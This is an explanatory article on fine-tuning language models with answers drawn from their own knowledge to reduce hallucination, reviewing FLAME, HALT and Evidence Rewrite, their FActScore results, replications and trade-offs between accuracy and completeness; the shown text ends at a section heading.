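# Building Fine-Tuning Demonstrations from a Model's Own Knowledge to Reduce Hallucination

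## Why training on correct answers can make a model less accurate

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers have it predict an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model has learned many facts as well as grammar and style. Its parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. This knowledge is large but uneven. It is good on well-known subjects such as Paris and the Beatles, but sparse or wrong on obscure ones such as a minor athlete or a niche piece of software.

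A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train it further on a much smaller collection of prompts with good answers so that it learns to produce similar answers. Each prompt-answer pair is a demonstration, and the answer supplied with the collection, written by a human or a stronger model, is the gold answer.

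Training on gold answers can make a model more prone to hallucination, that is, to stating false things as fact, even though the answers are mostly correct. The usual explanation is that a factual demonstration teaches both how to answer and what to claim, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) put it in *Stick to What You Know*. Suppose somebody asks about a little-known botanist, and the gold answer gives a birth year, a home town and two books. If the base model already knows these facts, training only shows it what a helpful reply looks like. Otherwise, training also pushes it towards a particular year and town that nothing in its weights supports. Becker and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to teach the year itself, because models need a lot of evidence to learn a new fact reliably and fine-tuning datasets are small. But the model can easily learn the habit of supplying a year,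 even when it has to guess.

In a classic controlled experiment, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on short factual questions and varied the share whose answers it did not already know. The model learned the unknown answers slowly, and its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion as it learned them. That study used one model and very short answers, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in newer models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts that the model had known beforehand peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. It did not fall when they trained on known facts only. They attribute most of the damage to new facts interfering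 with similar stored ones, rather than to a habit of guessing, but the unknown facts are the cause on either account. Using unusually accurate training answers does not help either. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, trained a model on more factual biographies than it could write itself, and the model became less factual.

Leading models still commonly guess, whatever the causes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of declining.

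### Changing the answers

If facts beyond the model's knowledge do the harm, one remedy is to take them out of the training answers. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, and they show that several methods which look quite different on the surface follow one procedure:

1. Decide whether the prompt needs processing at all. A request to summarise a supplied text, or for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, takes little factual knowledge. Some methods keep the gold answer for such prompts and work only on fact-seeking prompts, the ones that nobody could answer without factual knowledge. Others process everything.
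2. Choose a source answer. This is either the gold answer or a fresh one that the base model writes.
3. Break the source answer into atomic claims, single statements that can each be checked alone, and test each claim against the base model's knowledge.
4. Keep the claims that pass and remove the rest. A second model then turns what remains into fluent text, or writes a refusal if too little remains to answer the prompt.

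Methods carry out these steps differently, and some skip a few. For example, FLAME has the base model write the answers to fact-seeking prompts and then treats all of those answers as known, so it removes none.

The aim behind the procedure has a compact formal statement. Write P for a prompt, R for its gold answer and R′ for the new answer. C(R | P) is the set of atomic claims in R that the model has to supply itself, which leaves out anything the prompt already states. K(M_base) is the parametric knowledge of the base model. The new training set should then satisfy, for every prompt,

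C(R′ | P) ⊆ K(M_base)

Every claim in the new answer is something the base model knows. Claims here include knowledge the answer relies on but doesn't state. For example, writing a haiku requires knowing that it has three lines and how many syllables go in each.

The formula does not require the claims to be true or the answer to be useful. A bare refusal contains no factual claims, and the empty set is a subset of every set, so a training set made up entirely of refusals would meet the condition. In practice the methods stop well short of that, but answers that make fewer claims still meet the condition more easily.

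The larger practical difficulty is determining K(M_base), because researchers can't directly read off a list of the facts a model holds. They can only observe what it writes when prompted, which varies with the wording of the question and with chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random. A model may also store a fact but fail to recall it. Becker and colleagues cite concurrent work that found recall, more than storage, to be the main bottleneck.

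A model can also know a fact to different degrees. Gekhman and colleagues ask the model the same question several times, each time after a different set of worked examples, and sort facts into four levels, from those the model always gets right to those it never gets right. A method that either keeps or deletes each claim must choose a cutoff on that scale.

Each method relies on a proxy for knowledge. Some assume that the base model knows any claim it wrote. That assumption can fail because base models make things up, and because some of the claims they make consistently are false. Other methods take a claim from the gold answer and either measure the probability the model assigns to it or ask the model about it repeatedly and check whether the same fact recurs. Below, a "known claim" is one that passes whichever test a method uses.

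### Known and true

One demonstration that Becker and colleagues processed contained a correct claim that contradicted the base model's own answers. The prompt was "what is dark matter", and the gold answer included the claim that dark matter accounts for approximately 85% of the matter in the known universe. To test whether the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, knew this, they had another model write five differently worded questions about the claim and sampled two answers to each from Qwen3-4B-Base. All ten answers gave 27%.

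Dark matter makes up about 27% of the total mass and energy of the universe, so the model had attached a real figure to the wrong quantity. The figure is wrong as a share of matter, but the model gave it every time. The procedure therefore classified the 85% claim as unknown and deleted it. The new training answer kept the definition of dark matter and gave no percentage.

The method therefore deliberately removed a true sentence. The argument for removing it is that one demonstration is unlikely to correct a belief this firm, but does give the model practice in asserting something its own knowledge contradicts. The removal also makes the training answer less informative. If the gold answer had mistakenly said 27%, the same test would presumably have kept the sentence, because the model would have recalled that figure ten times out of ten.

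A claim is supported if a fact-checker finds outside evidence for it, whether or not the model knows it. The 85% figure is supported, although the model doesn't know it. "27% of matter" is unsupported but would count as known on this test.

Sometimes the mismatch means that none of the gold answer is kept. Another prompt quoted some lyrics and asked for the song. The gold answer correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model attributed the lyrics to U2's "Beautiful Day" in all ten answers, so the new training answer became a refusal.

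### Counting supported claims

Most studies of these methods score long answers with some version of a measure from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. Its unit is the atomic claim, for a good reason: 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote in their tests mixed supported and unsupported information, so marking whole sentences right or wrong loses too much. A language model splits an answer into claims, a retrieval system fetches passages from a chosen source such as Wikipedia, and a model judges whether the passages support each claim. For an answer y,

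f(y) = supported claims in y ÷ all claims in y

and FActScore is the average of f(y) over all the prompts that the model answers. "Supported" always means supported by that source. A true claim that Wikipedia happens to omit can count as an error.

The measure captures precision but ignores how much a model says. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by refusing often or writing less. The methods in question tend to produce more refusals and shorter answers, so it is important how refusals are scored. The original definition leaves them out of the average. Becker and colleagues instead count each refusal as a fully supported answer, so a model that refused every prompt would score 100%. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) leaves refusals out of its main score but adds a strict variant, in which an answer earns 1 if every claim is right and 0 if any claim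 is wrong or the model refuses. The choice of score can change how models rank. Claude 3 Haiku came first of the 15 models on the main score while answering only 73% of the prompts, but GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on the strict score.

Two simpler figures help check FActScore. The share supported is the percentage of claims, pooled across all non-refusal answers, that the evidence supports. Coverage is the total number of supported claims across the test set. If the share supported rises while coverage falls, the model is making fewer errors partly by saying less.

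Two test sets recur. The Biography test (Bios for short) comes from the original FActScore work. Its prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and Wikipedia is the evidence for checking the answer. In 2023, ChatGPT scored 80% on the best-known people and 16% on the most obscure. In WildHalu, from Zhao and colleagues, the model writes a paragraph about each of nearly 8,000 people, products, places and other things that real users had mentioned to a chatbot. About half of them have no Wikipedia page, so the evidence comes from a web search. Becker and colleagues use 500 prompts from each test set.

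Neither test measures whether a model is still a good assistant. Several studies test this with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. Two models answer each instruction, and a third model judges which answer is better. The win rate is the share of instructions on which the tested model's answer is picked, so it would be 50% against an equally good model. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent and the judge, which vary between studies. Lin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and their own conventionally trained models as opponents, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

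An experiment by Becker and colleagues shows why the factuality figures need reading side by side, and it also carries the evidence about unknown facts over from short questions to ordinary long answers. They built three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals (302, next to 1,777 real answers). The sets differed in how many of the claims that required knowledge were known to the base model: all of them, half, or none. These are the results on the 500 Biography prompts:

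| Known claims in training | Refusals | Coverage | Share supported | FActScore (refusals count as 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4% |

Training only on known claims raises FActScore by 31 points over the half-and-half set, but much of that gain comes from counting refusals in the average. Excluding refusals, as the original definition does, gives scores of roughly 47%, 37% and 38% for the three sets and reduces the gain to about 10 points. Some of those 10 points may also reflect which people the model declined to describe, since it can raise its average by skipping the names it would have got wrong. Coverage fell by more than a third.

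There is still an effect, and it also appears on WildHalu, where the share of claims supported was 84.7% after training on only known claims, against about 79% for the other two sets. Training on half unknown claims did as much harm as training on all unknown claims, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found that the harm rose proportionally with short questions. The comparison is imperfect because the answers in the set with no known claims were also shorter, averaging 12.6 claims against 16.5 in the fully known set. It also covers only one small model and one collection of demonstrations. If the pattern holds more widely, removing only some of the unknown claims from a training set may achieve little, and a method's test of what the model knows would have to catch most of them.

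## Letting the model write its own answers to factual prompts

A base model can supply its own training answers. If it writes them without looking anything up, their content has to come from its weights, so fine-tuning should no longer push it towards facts it never learned. FLAME, the method that Lin and colleagues developed in 2024, applies this idea to fact-seeking prompts during SFT. (A stage of preference training follows, which a later section covers.)

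### A pilot on biographies

Lin and colleagues first tried the idea on a single task, writing biographies, with Llama-2 7B, a small open model from Meta. They chose 500 people and had a larger chat model, Llama-2-Chat 70B, write biographies of five of them as examples. Given these examples, the 7B base model wrote ten biographies of each of the other 495 people, producing 4,950 demonstrations. Lin and colleagues built a second training set the same way, except that the base model could read ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia before writing. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both on 183 other people, without giving either model any passages.

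| Who wrote the biography | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with five examples | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with examples and Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Model fine-tuned on the self-written biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on the Wikipedia-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

(Claim counts are averages per biography.)

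Giving the base model Wikipedia passages raised the score of its biographies by 16.3 points, but a model trained on those biographies wrote worse ones than a model trained on biographies written without the passages. The first model had learned to include the kind of detail the passages supplied, and it had no passages at test time.

That result is hard to attribute to chance, because a 16-point lead disappeared. The evidence for self-written answers is much weaker. They beat the Wikipedia-backed answers by 2.2 points, with about two fewer wrong claims per biography and the same number of correct ones. The test covered only 183 people, and Lin and colleagues give no margin of error. The gap was much larger in their preference training (41.6 against 23.5), so self-written answers are probably better, but the SFT figures alone would not establish that.

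Training on self-written biographies also left the model scoring slightly below its base model. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on its own output learns no new facts. It only learns to do without examples in the prompt what it could already do with them. Self-written answers can therefore prevent damage, but they are unlikely to raise the model's score much above that of the prompted base model.

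### Extending the method to ordinary prompts

An ordinary fine-tuning set contains much besides biographies, and people are better than a base model at many of the things it should teach, such as telling a story on request or arguing against a post. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced only some of the answers. They worked with the larger Llama-2 70B and with 3,200 prompts from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, each with the human answer that other volunteers had ranked best. The procedure has four steps:

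1. Classify the prompts. Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model in the standard way on the human answers. They then asked this model, for each prompt, whether answering it required factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It said yes to 1,013 of the 3,200.
2. Find examples. For each fact-seeking prompt, a retrieval model looked up the five most similar prompts in the collection, along with their human answers. For "Please give me a brief history of coffee", these included a request for an outline of the history of Turkey and another for a brief history of Duke University's basketball team.
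3. Sample answers. The base model read the five examples and then the prompt, and wrote an answer. It did this ten times, choosing its words partly at random, so the answers differed. Lin and colleagues kept all ten.
4. Train. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the self-written answers to the 1,013 fact-seeking prompts and on the human answers to the other 2,187. They also mixed in 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, because the model would later act as a judge in preference training.

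The second step includes examples because a base model given only a question may well continue with more questions. The human answers about Turkey and basketball show the model how long an answer should be and how to format it, but they contain nothing about coffee. The new answer therefore takes its style from people and its facts from the model's weights, whereas ordinary SFT teaches style and facts together.

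The classifier is cruder because it relies on one yes-or-no question, and some of its decisions look doubtful. It marked a request to solve a cubic equation by Cardano's method as fact-seeking, so the base model's own attempts at the algebra replaced the human solution. It classified "Can you tell me a bit about what has gone into your creation?" as needing no facts. The larger gap in the procedure is that nobody checks the self-written answers, so if the base model made up a date for the arrival of coffee in Europe, that date went into the training set.

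### Results on Llama-2 70B

Lin and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned only on human answers, one fine-tuned only on self-written answers, and one fine-tuned on the mixture just described. They tested the models on the 183 biographies and two sets of varied factual prompts. Alpaca Fact consists of the 241 AlpacaEval prompts that the classifier marked as fact-seeking, and FAVA has 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from several sources. The numbers in brackets are the average counts of correct and wrong claims per answer. The win rate is measured on AlpacaEval against the model trained on human answers, whose own rate is 50% by definition.

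| Test | No fine-tuning (base model with five sample biographies) | Human answers | Self-written answers | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 53.1 (15.3 / 13.5) | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 48.5 (19.6 / 20.6) | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) |
| Alpaca Fact | – | 38.6 (16.7 / 29.0) | 42.0 (17.5 / 28.4) | 41.4 (18.3 / 27.7) |
| FAVA | – | 54.4 (21.2 / 25.8) | 53.3 (18.3 / 24.2) | 54.2 (19.3 / 22.4) |
| Win rate | – | 50.0% | 48.1% | 51.2% |

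On biographies, the model trained with standard SFT scored 8.4 points lower than the prompted base model. Training on the mixture recovered 4.8 of those points (57%), and training on self-written answers alone recovered 3.8 (45%). Most of the improvement came from leaving out errors. The mixture-trained model made 8.5 fewer claims per biography than the model trained on human answers, including 7.3 fewer wrong claims.

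Calling the 8.4 points a loss is slightly unfair to standard SFT, though, because the prompted base model wrote much shorter biographies, with about 29 claims against 48. Standard SFT added 5.8 correct claims per biography and 13.3 wrong ones. Its biographies are less reliable, but a reader who checked every claim would find more true statements in them.

Results on the other two test sets were mixed. On Alpaca Fact, the mixture raised the score by 2.8 points. The answers contained more correct claims as well as fewer wrong ones, so the gain did not come from brevity. On FAVA, the model made fewer errors but also fewer correct claims, and the score did not improve (54.2 against 54.4). FActScore was designed for biographies, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had carefully studied how well it works on other subjects.

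The win rates of 48.1% and 51.2% are both compatible with no change in helpfulness, since chance can move a win rate by about 3.5 points in either direction with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. They don't support the paper's conclusion that self-written answers alone make the model slightly less helpful and that the mixture avoids this loss. The result is still good for the method, because factual accuracy on biographies improved without a visible drop in judged helpfulness.

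Lin and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The mixture-trained model's written answers scored somewhat better on word overlap with reference answers, but its multiple-choice accuracy fell from 30.8% to 29.9%. They suggest that a method aimed at long answers may do little for short ones.

### How much the classifier matters

To test whether sorting the prompts helped, Lin and colleagues trained another model without the classifier. Every prompt, factual or not, had one human answer and ten self-written ones, and each training step used either kind with equal probability. This model scored 48.4 on biographies, compared with 49.5 with the classifier, and its win rate was 47.6%, compared with 51.2%.

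Identifying fact-seeking prompts seems less important for accuracy than Lin and colleagues suggest when they call it the key to their method. Without the classifier, the model still kept 3.7 of the 4.8 points gained on biographies. The classifier may matter more for helpfulness, because without it, half of the training on prompts for stories and advice comes from the base model's own attempts. But the 3.6-point difference in win rate is again close to what chance alone could produce.

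The model that scored 48.4 still got half of its practice on factual prompts from human answers, including whatever unknown facts they contained, yet it did as well as the model that had seen no human answers (48.5). On the usual explanation, it should have scored somewhere in between. This result is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in which Becker and colleagues cut the share of unknown claims from all to half and saw no improvement, although the shares in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

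The self-written answers may have helped partly by teaching the model to stop sooner. All three models trained on them wrote shorter biographies than the standard model, with 39 to 42 claims instead of 48. If the details a model adds last are the ones it is least sure of, cutting them would raise the score whether or not the training answers contained unknown facts. The experiment did not control for length, so it can't separate the effect of writing shorter biographies from the effect of avoiding unknown facts in training.

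### Two attempts to repeat the result

Two groups repeated the SFT stage in 2026, and neither found a gain as large as the original. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) followed the original more closely. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they retrained models using five methods for improving factual accuracy. For FLAME, they used the same base model, Llama-2 70B, and rebuilt the training data from published sources because Lin and colleagues had not released their code. Becker and colleagues used a much smaller and newer model, Qwen 3 4B, with nearly the same set of Open Assistant prompts (3,468).

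| Study | Base model | Test | Human answers | Mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | Biographies | 44.7 | 49.5 | +4.8 |
| | | Alpaca Fact | 38.6 | 41.4 | +2.8 |
| | | FAVA | 54.4 | 54.2 | −0.2 |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-2 70B | Biographies | 53.9 | 54.6 | +0.7 |
| | | Alpaca Fact | 44.3 | 45.5 | +1.2 |
| | | FAVA | 54.7 | 54.2 | −0.5 |
| Becker and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | Biographies | 34.1 | 33.4 | −0.7 |
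| | | WildHalu | 74.4 | 74.4 | 0.0 |

Amatya and colleagues count FLAME's factuality claim as reproduced, but they base this on the complete method with preference training, which beat its conventional counterpart by 2.6 points. The SFT stage alone gained 0.7 points on biographies, which is well within measurement noise. When they scored one model twice on the same 64 prompts with a related claim-checking measure, the results differed by 1.5 points. Given that difference, the pilot's 2.2 points don't look very secure either.

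Amatya and colleagues report an oddly high score of 53.9 for standard SFT, nine points above what Lin and colleagues measured for the same kind of model and slightly above the prompted base model's score in the original study. The two groups assembled their training data and scoring tools separately, so small differences between their scores mean little, but nine points is a large gap. If standard SFT did little damage in the repetition, self-written answers had little to repair. A score for the prompted base model in the new setup would have settled whether this happened, but Amatya and colleagues don't give one.

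Helpfulness, measured by win rate against a conventional model with preference training, fell from 26.1% with human answers to 19.3% with the mixture. In the original study it rose slightly, from 27.1% to 29.1%. A drop of nearly seven points is too large to be chance in the judging. It may have happened because Amatya and colleagues left the 1,630 grading examples out of the mixture. They also trained each model only once and used a newer judge, because OpenAI had retired the original one. The result therefore casts doubt on the claim that self-written answers don't reduce helpfulness, but it doesn't show what caused the drop.

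They also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the same data and again saw no clear gain from the SFT stage. This is weak evidence about FLAME because Llama-2 70B had written the answers to the factual prompts. The 8B model was therefore imitating another model's knowledge, which the method is meant to avoid.

In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the models refused at most six times in 500 prompts, so refusals can't be hiding an effect. The results look slightly worse on the other measures than on FActScore. The share of claims that the evidence supported fell from 36.0% to 34.0% on biographies and from 76.6% to 73.0% on WildHalu. The number of supported claims on biographies hardly changed (5,066 against 5,061), so the model trained on its own answers added roughly 800 unsupported claims and practically no supported ones. The method worked by removing errors in the original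 study, but the number of errors rose in this one.

### Why the gain may have disappeared

Becker and colleagues point out that the method relies on a weak assumption, that a base model knows whatever it writes. If the model guesses a birth year, its answer contains a detail it doesn't know, just as a human-written answer might. Training on either answer gives the model the same practice in guessing, although the human's year is probably right.

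A small model guesses more often, so its self-written answers should be worse. In the pilot, about 60% of the claims in the 7B base model's own biographies were wrong, compared with 47% for the 70B model. Open Assistant questions are probably easier than biographies of obscure people, but the training answers must still have contained many errors. Replacing human answers with self-written ones looks especially unhelpful for Qwen 3 4B. Becker and colleagues ran a recall test on the human answers and found that the base model could already recall 79% of the claims that required knowledge. FLAME discards such an answer, in which perhaps one claim in five is unknown to the model, and replaces it with one where the share of guesses could easily be higher.

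Size can't be the whole explanation, because Amatya and colleagues used the original 70B model and also saw almost no gain from SFT. And in the original study, the 70B model improved even though its training answers must have contained errors.

Errors that a model makes consistently may do more harm than errors that vary from sample to sample. If a base model has no idea when a botanist was born, ten sampled answers will tend to give several different years, and training on all ten pushes the model towards no year in particular. But Qwen3-4B-Base named the same wrong song in all ten of its answers about the "Dear Prudence" lyrics, so any training answers it wrote for that prompt would very likely repeat the mistake. Self-written answers can't correct a false belief like this and may entrench it. Becker and colleagues raise this as a flaw of the approach, but they did not measure how many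 of the errors in FLAME's training answers were consistent.

This also makes the number of samples important. Lin and colleagues kept ten answers per factual prompt. The procedure Becker and colleagues describe uses one, and their training went through the data five times. The model therefore trains repeatedly on the same random guess, whereas ten different guesses would partly cancel out. That could explain why the errors increased, though nobody has tested it by varying only the number of samples.

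Becker and colleagues also mention the loss of known facts as a drawback. A human answer may include relevant facts that the model has already learned but wouldn't produce on its own, and FLAME discards them with the rest of the answer. This loss is real, but it fits the results less well. A model trained on fewer useful facts should give fewer of them in its answers, yet the number of supported claims didn't fall on biographies and fell by only about 2% on WildHalu.

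The two setups differed in many other ways. Becker and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify the prompts, whereas Lin and colleagues used their own fine-tuned model. Becker and colleagues also chose examples with a different retrieval model, dropped examples that didn't fit in the available space, and dropped a prompt entirely if fewer than three examples were left. Their learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times as high, as one might expect for a much smaller model. Any of these differences could matter, and a single comparison can't separate their effects.

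Errors in the self-written answers are the best supported of these explanations. Becker and colleagues also checked the base model's drafts against Wikipedia and trained only on the claims that passed. With the same base model and prompts, this did improve on standard SFT.

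## Checking the model's drafts before training on them

A second model can help keep a base model's mistakes out of its self-written training answers by comparing each draft with a reliable source, such as a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. Training then uses only the parts that agree with the source. A claim counts as known if the base model wrote it and the second model confirmed it.

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind that covers mathematics and code as well as facts.

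### Deleting errors, or stopping at the first one

HALT turns each prompt in a training set into a new demonstration in four steps:

1. Write a draft. The base model sees four other prompts with their gold answers, picked at random, and then answers the prompt itself.
2. Split the draft into fragments. A specialised model extracts atomic claims from biographies, and Llama3-405B, a large model from Meta, divides mathematical solutions into steps. Medical answers split at full stops and code splits at line breaks.
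3. Check the fragments. Llama3-405B compares each biographical claim with the person's full Wikipedia article. For other answers, it reads the draft beside the gold answer and looks for the first mistake.
4. Edit the draft. In a biography, HALT deletes the wrong claims and keeps the rest. In a chain of reasoning, it cuts everything from the first mistake onwards and writes "Unsure from here" in its place.

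Factual answers and calculations are edited differently because a wrong birth year doesn't make a correct list of books any less correct, whereas a wrong step in a calculation usually spoils the steps after it. In a draft solving 4x² + 3x − 7 = 0, the model named the standard form of a quadratic equation, misquoted the formula for solving it and got 3 and −10 instead of 1 and −7/4. The training answer kept the remark about the standard form, followed by "Unsure from here". In another draft, the model called Barack Obama the 45th president and described his dog Sunny as a deceased German Shepherd. The training answer kept only the statement that Obama had a dog called Sunny.

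If no claim in a biography passes the check, the whole training answer becomes "Unsure from here". The prompts in the biography examples also tell the model to list only facts it is certain about, so it learns to be cautious when a prompt asks for it.

### Choosing a worse or a better draft

HALT has a setting, α, that controls how much the trained model says. The base model writes N drafts per prompt instead of one, and the checker ranks them from the lowest share of correct fragments to the highest. HALT then edits the draft at position

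n* = ⌈αN⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Franzmeyer and colleagues used five drafts and set α to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Suppose the model writes five biographies of an obscure botanist, with these invented counts:

| Position, worst first | Claims | Correct claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
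| 5 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

At α = 0.4, the formula picks position 2, and the training answer contains three claims. At 0.6 it contains five, and at 0.8 it contains six. (In their text, Franzmeyer and colleagues describe using the third-best, second-best and best drafts, which is one place higher than their formula gives.)

α changes how soon the model learns to stop. It doesn't affect the accuracy of the training data, since all these training answers are fully correct according to the checker. For Daniel the Stylite, a fifth-century saint, the training answer at α = 0.4 gave only the date of death. At 0.6 it added an approximate birth year and the fact that Daniel was a Christian saint, and at 0.8 it also gave the feast day.

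A low setting may also remove some guesses. If the model got little right in a draft, the few correct claims are more likely to be ones it gets right every time. HALT doesn't test this directly, because it doesn't check whether a claim recurs in the other drafts. The setting also can't go very low, because training on the worst drafts sometimes produced models whose answers had almost no correct content.

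### What HALT gained and what it cost

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested HALT on four models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B) and four kinds of task: Wikipedia-style biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems. They scored each answer on two measures:

- Correctness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number given.
- Completeness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs.

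Their best-known result comes from a single Llama3-70B trained on an equal mix of all four tasks, with α at 0.4. Its average correctness was 87%, compared with 51% for the same model trained on the gold answers. Its average completeness was 25%. The abstract's figure of 53% is relative, meaning that the model kept 53% of the completeness that standard SFT achieves. (The introduction gives 51% completeness, which matches neither figure and is probably a slip.)

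These percentages imply that standard SFT's completeness was about 47%. On a question that needs ten fragments, the standard model would then give about 4.7 correct fragments and 4.5 wrong ones, while the HALT model would give 2.5 correct ones and 0.4 wrong ones. By this estimate, HALT removes about nine in ten errors and nearly half of the correct content. The conversion is only rough, since the averages cover very different tasks.

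Shortening the answers might have produced such a gain whatever was cut, and might also explain FLAME's results. Franzmeyer and colleagues controlled for this with random trimming, which cuts fragments off the end of the training answers until their average length matches HALT's. They also trained the model either to answer in full or to refuse. The table gives F1 scores for Llama3-70B. F1 is the harmonic mean of correctness and completeness, so it is low if either is low. The figures in brackets measure completeness against what the base model got right in its own draft, instead of against a full answer.

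| Training answers | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answers | 0.26 (0.35) | 0.68 (0.75) | 0.80 (0.87) | 0.44 (0.71) |
| Random trimming | 0.12 (0.26) | 0.64 (0.75) | 0.82 (0.88) | 0.38 (0.75) |
| Full answer or refusal | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.53 (0.68) | 0.75 (0.82) | 0.19 (0.48) |
| HALT | 0.33 (0.68) | 0.68 (0.87) | 0.81 (0.88) | 0.41 (0.83) |

On biographies, HALT scored far above random trimming, so it matters which claims the training answers leave out. On medical questions it made no difference, perhaps because the base model already got 84% of its fragments right, so there was little to remove.

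HALT's advantage over standard SFT depends on whether answers are expected to be complete. When scored against a full answer, HALT was better only on biographies, and elsewhere it lost about as much completeness as it gained in correctness. HALT looks much better in the bracketed figures, which don't penalise a model for omitting facts its base model never produced. Those figures are a fair test of whether a model stays within its knowledge, but a reader who needs the omitted facts still has to find them elsewhere.

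HALT also needs a base model whose drafts contain enough correct claims. Many of the people in the biography set were obscure, and only about 6% of the claims in the drafts by Gemma2-9B and Mistral-7B were correct, which is less than one per biography. HALT scored lower than standard SFT for Gemma2-9B (0.09 against 0.15) and about the same for Mistral-7B (0.13 against 0.14).

The checker was fairly accurate. Franzmeyer and colleagues labelled 300 answers per task by hand and found that it misjudged 0.27 of the 9.6 claims in an average biography. The checker did worse on code, where it misjudged an average of 1.14 of 7.9 lines.

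These scores treat all fragments as equally valuable, so they only partly reflect what is lost when a solution is cut short. One problem was to find what fraction of a rectangle a triangle with the same base and height covers. At α = 0.4, the training answer ended after calculating the triangle's area. Both of its steps were correct, but they didn't answer the question. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers from a HALT model (α = 0.6) against those of the base Llama3-70B, HALT won 66% of the decided comparisons on biographies but only 42% to 45% on the other three tasks. Any one of those three results could be due to chance, but together they come to 149 wins and 188 losses.

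The Add-On HALT variant avoids some of this loss by keeping the doubtful steps and marking them as uncertain. On mathematics, medicine and code, the unmarked parts of its answers were about as correct as ordinary HALT answers, and the full answers were about as complete as those from a model trained on unedited drafts. Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't try this on biographies, where a model could keep adding claims marked as uncertain indefinitely.

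### Asking for a longer draft first

Deleting claims shortens the training answers, and a model trained on short answers learns to give short answers. Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues introduced in 2026, tries to prevent this by starting with more material. It keeps the gold answers for prompts that aren't fact-seeking, as FLAME does, and processes the others as follows:

1. The base model writes a draft.
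2. The base model reads its draft and writes a second one, twice as long, that keeps everything in the first and adds new facts.
3. GPT-4o-mini splits the second draft into atomic claims. The instructions for this step insist on claims that make sense alone, because nobody can check "He has appeared in numerous films" without knowing who "he" is.
4. A search finds five Wikipedia pages for each claim, and GPT-4o-mini judges, as in FActScore, whether the five most relevant passages from them support it.
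5. GPT-4o-mini writes a fluent answer using only the supported claims. If they are too few to answer the prompt, it writes that it doesn't know.

The second step looks risky, because a model that has to double the length of its answer will presumably run out of things it knows and start guessing. But the checker removes most of the bad guesses, and any extra facts the model gets right stay in. Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B with and without this step:

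| Test | Second draft | Refusals | Coverage | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | No | 4 | 6,344 | 79.2% |
| WildHalu | Yes | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% |
| Biographies | No | 14 | 2,453 | 37.8% |
| Biographies | Yes | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |

The second draft raised coverage by 24% on WildHalu and 49% on biographies, and it slightly raised the share of claims that were supported. On biographies, the model made about 1,200 more supported claims and 960 more unsupported ones, so 56% of the additional claims were supported, well above its previous average. Brevity can't explain the higher share, because the answers became longer. However, the 0.9-point gain in that share on WildHalu is small enough to be noise, and each figure comes from one training run.

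Checking seems to help even without the second draft. The share of claims that were supported was 6.2 points higher on WildHalu and 3.8 points higher on biographies than after training on FLAME's unchecked drafts, although some other methods did better.

Adding the second, longer draft made the model less likely to refuse questions about invented concepts. These questions are part of UnknownBench, a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. The model refused 50.9% of them without the second draft and 39.1% with it, compared with 43.9% after standard SFT. This is probably because checking a short draft more often leaves nothing to write, so the training set contains more refusals.

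### Labelling doubtful steps instead of deleting them

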